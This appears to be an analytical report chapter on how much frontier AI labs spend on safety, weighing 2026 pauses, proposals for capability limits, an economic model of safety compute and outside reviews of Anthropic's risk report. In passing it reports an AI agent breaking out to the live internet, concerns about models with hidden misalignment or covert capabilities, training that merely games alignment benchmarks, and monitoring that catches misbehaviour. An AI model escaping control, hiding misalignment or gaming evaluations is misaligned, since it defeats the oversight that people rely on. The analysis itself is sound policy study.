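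OpenAI prefers evidence-based limits to a fixed number of days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The shared rules are meant partly to keep careful labs from falling behind, and OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

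OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Labs can calculate it easily, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that caused trouble in the summer.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks labs should keep slowing down on their own where necessary and could do more of it, but that lasting safety probably needs shared standards for every lab, including those in other countries. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also raises a difficulty for any such rule, including a shared standard, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify.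 A fixed wait avoids part of this problem because an auditor only has to check dates, but 60 days may be far too short for one model and unnecessary for another.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Parts of the plan are open to this charge. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a similar amount whatever a company's size, so they would be a heavier burden for a small developer than for Anthropic. A shared wait would also help keep the labs in their current order. But the wait applies only to a lab with a much stronger model, so it would mostly delay the leading companies and would not affect a smaller company until it caught up.

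In September, Trump objected to a slowdown on different grounds, arguing that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot". If only American labs had to wait, they would again lose substantial ground to rivals, in this case Chinese developers.

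## What the spending shows about willingness to pay

On narrow definitions, labs put a small share of their R&D into safety. Anthropic put 6% of its R&D compute into safety research in one week of July 2026, and OpenAI may have spent 1.6% to 4.4% of its 2025 R&D budget on safety. Labs often say that rivals, American or Chinese, limit what they can give up for safety. If so, a small share is a sign of competition more than of indifference. There are at least three other explanations, and each implies something different about what a lab would do if someone asked it to put more into safety.

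### Four explanations for a small share

Labs may spend little on safety because it requires little. A lab that can make its models acceptably safe with 6% of its R&D compute has no reason to use 20%. If so, independent assessors should find that the lab's own safeguards make its models safe, and the safety staff should have little use for more chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for chips it did not get, which counts against this explanation, at least for research on superintelligence.

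The lab may know that its models need more work and refuse to pay for it. The clearest evidence would be a record of managers agreeing that a measure would reduce a serious risk, then rejecting it because of its cost. Such a lab would also keep refusing after its rivals had adopted the measure, when it could no longer cite competition as the reason. The public accounts of OpenAI's refusals don't include the managers' reasons.

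A lab that would spend more on safety if its rivals did should do so once an agreement binds them all. Until then, it should lobby for rules strict enough to change its own conduct. In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a lab can make a public call like this without spending anything until others agree, so its private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its willingness to pay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, on which it was based, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company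 that wanted some rules, but not the most expensive ones, might well have written such a bill.

The lab may also be filing safety projects under product development or model training. An audit of its job logs would then raise the measured safety share without any change in the work itself. In the earlier example, counting all the mixed work raised the share from 6% to 20%. Such an audit could show that a lab wasn't neglecting safety, but it would provide little evidence about willingness to pay, because the lab would have done much of that work anyway to sell its product.

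More than one explanation can apply to the same lab. For example, a lab might find it cheap to protect against ordinary misuse but refuse to pay for research on superintelligence unless other labs do the same.

### Refusals, short tests and pauses

When a lab refuses to pay for something, we learn only that it values it at less than the price, so a refusal tells us less when the price is high. Suppose outside testers get one week with a model and ask for the 20 business days in the EU's code. At the illustrative $27 million a day, the three extra weeks would cost the lab about $575 million. A lab that refuses may value those weeks at anything less than that, which could be true of a company that cares a great deal about safety.

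Suppose the testers instead ask for four times as many attempts a day, which would cost $500,000 in compute. In the earlier example, this helped about as much as the longer window. A lab that refused would have shown that it valued much better testing at less than half a million dollars. Refusing an inexpensive request is therefore more damaging evidence than refusing an expensive one, and testers' complaints about rationed access to models deserve at least as much attention as the number of days they get for testing. OpenAI's limits on which employees Apollo's team may speak to freely also save the company very little money, though it may have been protecting valuable trade secrets.

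We can't place OpenAI's refusals of chips to its Superalignment team on this scale, because we don't know the price.

The 2026 pauses indicate the minimum that each company was willing to pay. On the same assumption of $27 million a day, OpenAI's September pause cost up to $301 million if every day delayed a release. But this minimum applies to a company whose agent has just reached the live internet, and OpenAI might have paid much less a month earlier. Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training probably cost less, but Anthropic made it without pressure from a public incident.

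The $301 million floor is the price of containing a model and the $575 million ceiling is the price of testing one, so the two can't be combined into a range for how much labs value safety.

### The companies' case and the critics' reply

The companies can argue that a separate safety budget leaves out most of their safety work. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests is part of ordinary development, so a lab that integrates safety well might have a smaller safety team than one that treats it as an afterthought. Labs also learn from released products about failures that nobody thought to test for. Safety research can also use only so much money at once. New researchers need supervision, and Jan Leike said in 2023 that no existing alignment method was really fit to run at scale.

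Amodei adds that some sacrifices never appear in a safety budget at all. In October 2026 he replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who had criticised Anthropic's record. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply. Amodei lists steps from the past year that he says were very costly commercially:

- supporting SB 53, the California safety law, when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed;
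- strict biological safeguards, after worrying results in trials of how much the models could help an attacker;
- delaying Mythos;
- a clash with the US Department of War;
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The gift of stock may be the largest item. If the gift amounts to 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $48 billion at May's valuation, more than 60 times the rough estimate of Anthropic's yearly safety spending. But as with the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, shareholders bear the cost, and research managers don't have to give up any chips.

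Calvin's own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute, its in-house chip design team, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and the end of its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had also written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei answered that the compute deals and similar items were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and that the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were real and substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Those sacrifices are weaker evidence of what the company would choose freely.

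Critics have a good answer to the argument about ordinary development, which is that a lab gives up nothing by doing safety work its customers pay for, and customers are unlikely to pay for research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he also complained that learning from deployment guarantees periodic failures, and a lab may not be able to correct the worst ones afterwards.

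The companies' strongest argument is that safety research can absorb only so many resources, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI refused chips to researchers who had a use for them. The labs are also partly responsible for the limit. Their capabilities teams find uses for roughly three times as much compute each year because the labs have hired people and built systems for that purpose. Automated researchers should raise the limit further, since the agents that Chen and colleagues tested already turned compute into working fixes for known alignment failures. The companies' argument still holds for problems without a reliable test, where more agents may only produce more work that nobody can check.

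Amodei's more general defence is what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a lab at the frontier can show that responsible development is possible and push others to match it, so staying at the frontier is part of the safety strategy. This may be true, but if capabilities research counts as a contribution to safety, no division of the budget could show that a company was neglecting safety.

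### What share would be enough?

In 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors proposed spending at least one-third of AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to R&D, as in the earlier estimate, a third of its R&D compute would cost about $3.7 billion a year, compared with about $670 million for safety now. To reach one-third, the company could move $3 billion a year of compute from capabilities research to safety. It could also leave capabilities research unchanged and spend another $4.6 billion a year on safety, which is more than its annual operating profit would be at the second quarter's rate.

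A third is a round number, and it covers more than alignment. "Ethical use" could include a lot of work on bias and content rules, so a lab that counted its spending generously might report a share well above 6% and much closer to a third.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. These minimums would limit capabilities research without regulating it directly. For example, if customers had to receive at least 40% of a lab's compute and safety research at least 20%, capabilities research could use no more than 40%.

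*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes another of the group's proposals, a cap on the existential risk that each company may create in a month, for example 1%, as judged by outside assessors. A lab that stayed at this cap for 18 months would create a total risk of about 17% (1 − 0.99¹⁸). The cap has the advantage of regulating the risk itself rather than the effort put into safety, but nobody knows how to measure a monthly risk of 1% reliably.

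### Gan's model of safety compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra compute for safety should come from. He imagines a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The lab starts with an AI that can automate coding and, at full speed, would take 18 months to build one that outperforms the best human experts. During this period, humanity may permanently lose control of AI. A regulator tries to reduce that risk while limiting both the loss of service to customers and the delay in reaching each new level of capability.

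The danger in any month is:

*(danger of operating at this level + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)*

*S* is the lab's accumulated safety knowledge, so knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes later. If *s* is safety's share of compute, each month adds this much knowledge:

*0.086 × (½ + ½ √(s / 5%))*

Half of what the lab learns at its starting share needs no dedicated compute. Gan gives the study of released models as an example, which grants the companies one of their main arguments. The square root represents diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling the share to 14.8% raises it by 36%.

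In the main plan, customers give up about 2.1 months' worth of their normal service over the 18 months, and the lab uses more of the extra safety compute early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In both cases the plan roughly halves the cumulative danger. The results differ because of the starting probability, which Gan takes from other people's judgements of the risk.

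The table compares a simpler version of the plan, in which the shares stay constant, with two ways of meeting the one-third proposal. The one-third rows use Gan's formulas and count only compute.

| Plan | Safety | Capabilities | Customers | Safety's share of R&D compute | Finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 50% | 45% | 9% | 18 |
| Gan's plan, paid for by customers | 14.8% | 50% | 35.2% | 23% | 18 |
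| One third of R&D, paid for by customers | 25% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 18 |
| One third of R&D, taken from capabilities | 18.3% | 36.7% | 45% | 33% | 19.8 |

If the lab took all the compute for the increase to a third from customers, they would lose about a quarter of their service during the period. If it took the compute from capabilities research instead, it would finish less than two months late. The delay is short because research speed falls only with the square root of research compute, and the lab's total compute keeps growing during the delay.

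Even so, slowing research isn't always the better choice, because a delay also makes customers wait for the benefits of the finished system. If all the chips used for capabilities research could serve customers afterwards, customers would lose a lot by waiting, and it would be better to take the safety compute from them. If none of the chips could, the lab should slow its research too. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5% of the lab's compute after the period ends.

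The answer also depends on how much compute the lab already gives to research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's figures that paying customers account for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. Capabilities research becomes the cheaper source of compute when research's share reaches 64%, even if customers could use every chip it freed. The share left after customers is above that threshold at 73% if they account for 27%, but just below it at 62% if they account for 38%. Both figures suggest that the assumed R&D share of 50% was too low. If everything not spent on customers counted as R&D, the estimate of Anthropic's yearly safety spending would rise from $770 million to between $930 million and $1.1 billion.

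The size of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is. Gan chose the 0.086 figure so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a judgement he adapted from the AI Futures Project. This implies that one year of safety research, at only 5% of compute, removes almost two thirds of all later danger (1 − e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.64). Nobody has evidence that alignment research works this well. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, moving a unit of compute to safety from capabilities research would no longer reduce the danger more than moving one from customers, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level and learn too little in the extra time.

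In the main version, Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its compute. The companion paper on risk ceilings examines a much stricter plan. Under that plan, a catastrophe risk of 8% remains at one level of safety productivity, and customers lose 13% of their service over five years, compared with less than 0.4% under the plan above.

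The lab in Gan's model simply does what the regulator decides, so the model can help a government choose a minimum share but can't predict how much a company would spend voluntarily. It is also a useful check on the claim that a higher share would be ruinous, since spending even a third of R&D compute on safety delays the lab by less than two months. A real lab might still consider a two-month delay ruinous if it put the lab behind a rival.

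### Spending more is not the same as being safer

A lab can spend heavily on safety with poor results, or be safe for reasons unrelated to its spending. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

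The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, we can't credit the low risk to Anthropic's safety spending. A careless lab with equally limited models would have had much of the same protection without spending anything on safety. The protection also disappears as models improve, so a lab could double its safety budget every year and still become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on the models' limited abilities. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. If a model did have a hidden misalignment that affected everything it did, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely"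 to prevent a catastrophe.

This protection already shows signs of weakening. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in its previous report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

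The August report also described a safeguard that cost money but did not work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post interpreting the report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic's financial accounts would have looked the same with or without the gap.

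Higher scores on alignment benchmarks can also mislead. Companies publish these scores, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Judging whether safety spending works therefore requires evidence from outside the tests that the lab trains against, such as how often monitors catch or miss misbehaviour in real use.

### Spending under the White House accord

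On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment;
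- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

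All six companies will probably be spending more on auditors and internal checks at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. The increase would show that they are complying with a promise or a legal requirement, but not that they care more about safety or are more willing to pay for it. A company that has made a public promise to the president alongside its competitors has reasons to keep it even if it thinks the auditor is a waste of money, and a legal requirement gives it an even stronger reason to spend.

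Signing was voluntary, so it is evidence of willingness to pay, but only limited evidence. Each company accepted the expected cost on the condition that its main American rivals did too, and refusing would have offended the White House. The accord also sets no minimum for the size of the internal team or the amount of work the auditor must do, so a company could comply at little cost, perhaps by giving existing staff a new title.

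The lack of a required budget makes it easier to recognise voluntary spending. Suppose a lab could satisfy the accord for $5 million a year but spends $40 million on the same functions. Only the extra $35 million is evidence of willingness to pay. If rivalry was the main thing holding labs back, many should go well beyond the minimum now that all six have signed. If most do only the minimum, rivalry was probably a weaker excuse than they claimed, although they could still point to competitors in China and companies that never signed.

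Commitments a company made before the agreement can also help show what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and cited both the agreement and the company's own promise from earlier in September. The earlier promise suggests that Anthropic would have admitted evaluators without the agreement, though perhaps not so soon or so many. OpenAI's November announcement, by contrast, cited only the company's promises to the White House.

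### Do labs adopt only cheap safety measures?

Christiano's and Leike's arguments about competition suggest that developers will adopt safety measures only when they sacrifice little by doing so. Much of the record fits this prediction. OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, which made them more popular, and refused chips to researchers whose work would not soon have helped it sell products. Testing time for some models shrank to days as competition increased. OpenAI's grants to outside researchers were tiny compared with its R&D spending. Anthropic's framework seemed to require security against state-backed hackers, which could have forced the company to pause for years, but before that happened it withdrew its promise to pause even if competitors did not.

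Other evidence doesn't fit, because both companies have taken expensive measures, though the motive for each is debatable. Both paused valuable training in 2026. OpenAI runs monitors that use a fifth as much compute as the inference they check, and says it will not charge customers for them. Anthropic limits its most capable model to partners, and its biological safeguards presumably drive away some legitimate users.

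So the prediction is false if we take "only" literally. The weaker claim that labs adopt cheap measures much more readily than expensive ones is well supported but not very interesting, because the same is true of almost anything a company buys.

The interesting version lies between these two, but nobody has stated it precisely enough to test, partly because it isn't clear what "little" means. The $770 million estimate for Anthropic's yearly safety spending is less than 2% of its revenue at the second quarter's rate, but about a fifth of its operating profit. Leike's 10% performance tax comes closest to a number, but it was a guess about what would drive customers away. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't test that guess, because customers don't pay for the monitoring.

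The prediction is also unclear about when a lab has adopted a measure. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute and Anthropic's promise to pause were both voluntary and potentially very expensive. They are strong evidence against the prediction if a promise counts as adoption, but some of the best evidence for it if the company must first bear the expense.

A testable version might be that no lab will hold back a finished flagship model for more than two months for safety when it acts alone, has had no recent incident and faces no pressure from customers or a government. The publicly documented pauses of 2026 don't refute this, since they were shorter, followed incidents or stopped something other than a release. Anthropic's delay of Mythos might refute it, but the company would have to say how long it held the model back and what else contributed to the delay. Whether the evidence refutes a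 prediction like this also depends heavily on the threshold. Anthropic's 6% would refute a prediction that no lab will voluntarily give more than 5% of its R&D compute to safety research, at least for that week in July, but no lab's published figures would refute the same prediction with a threshold of 10%.
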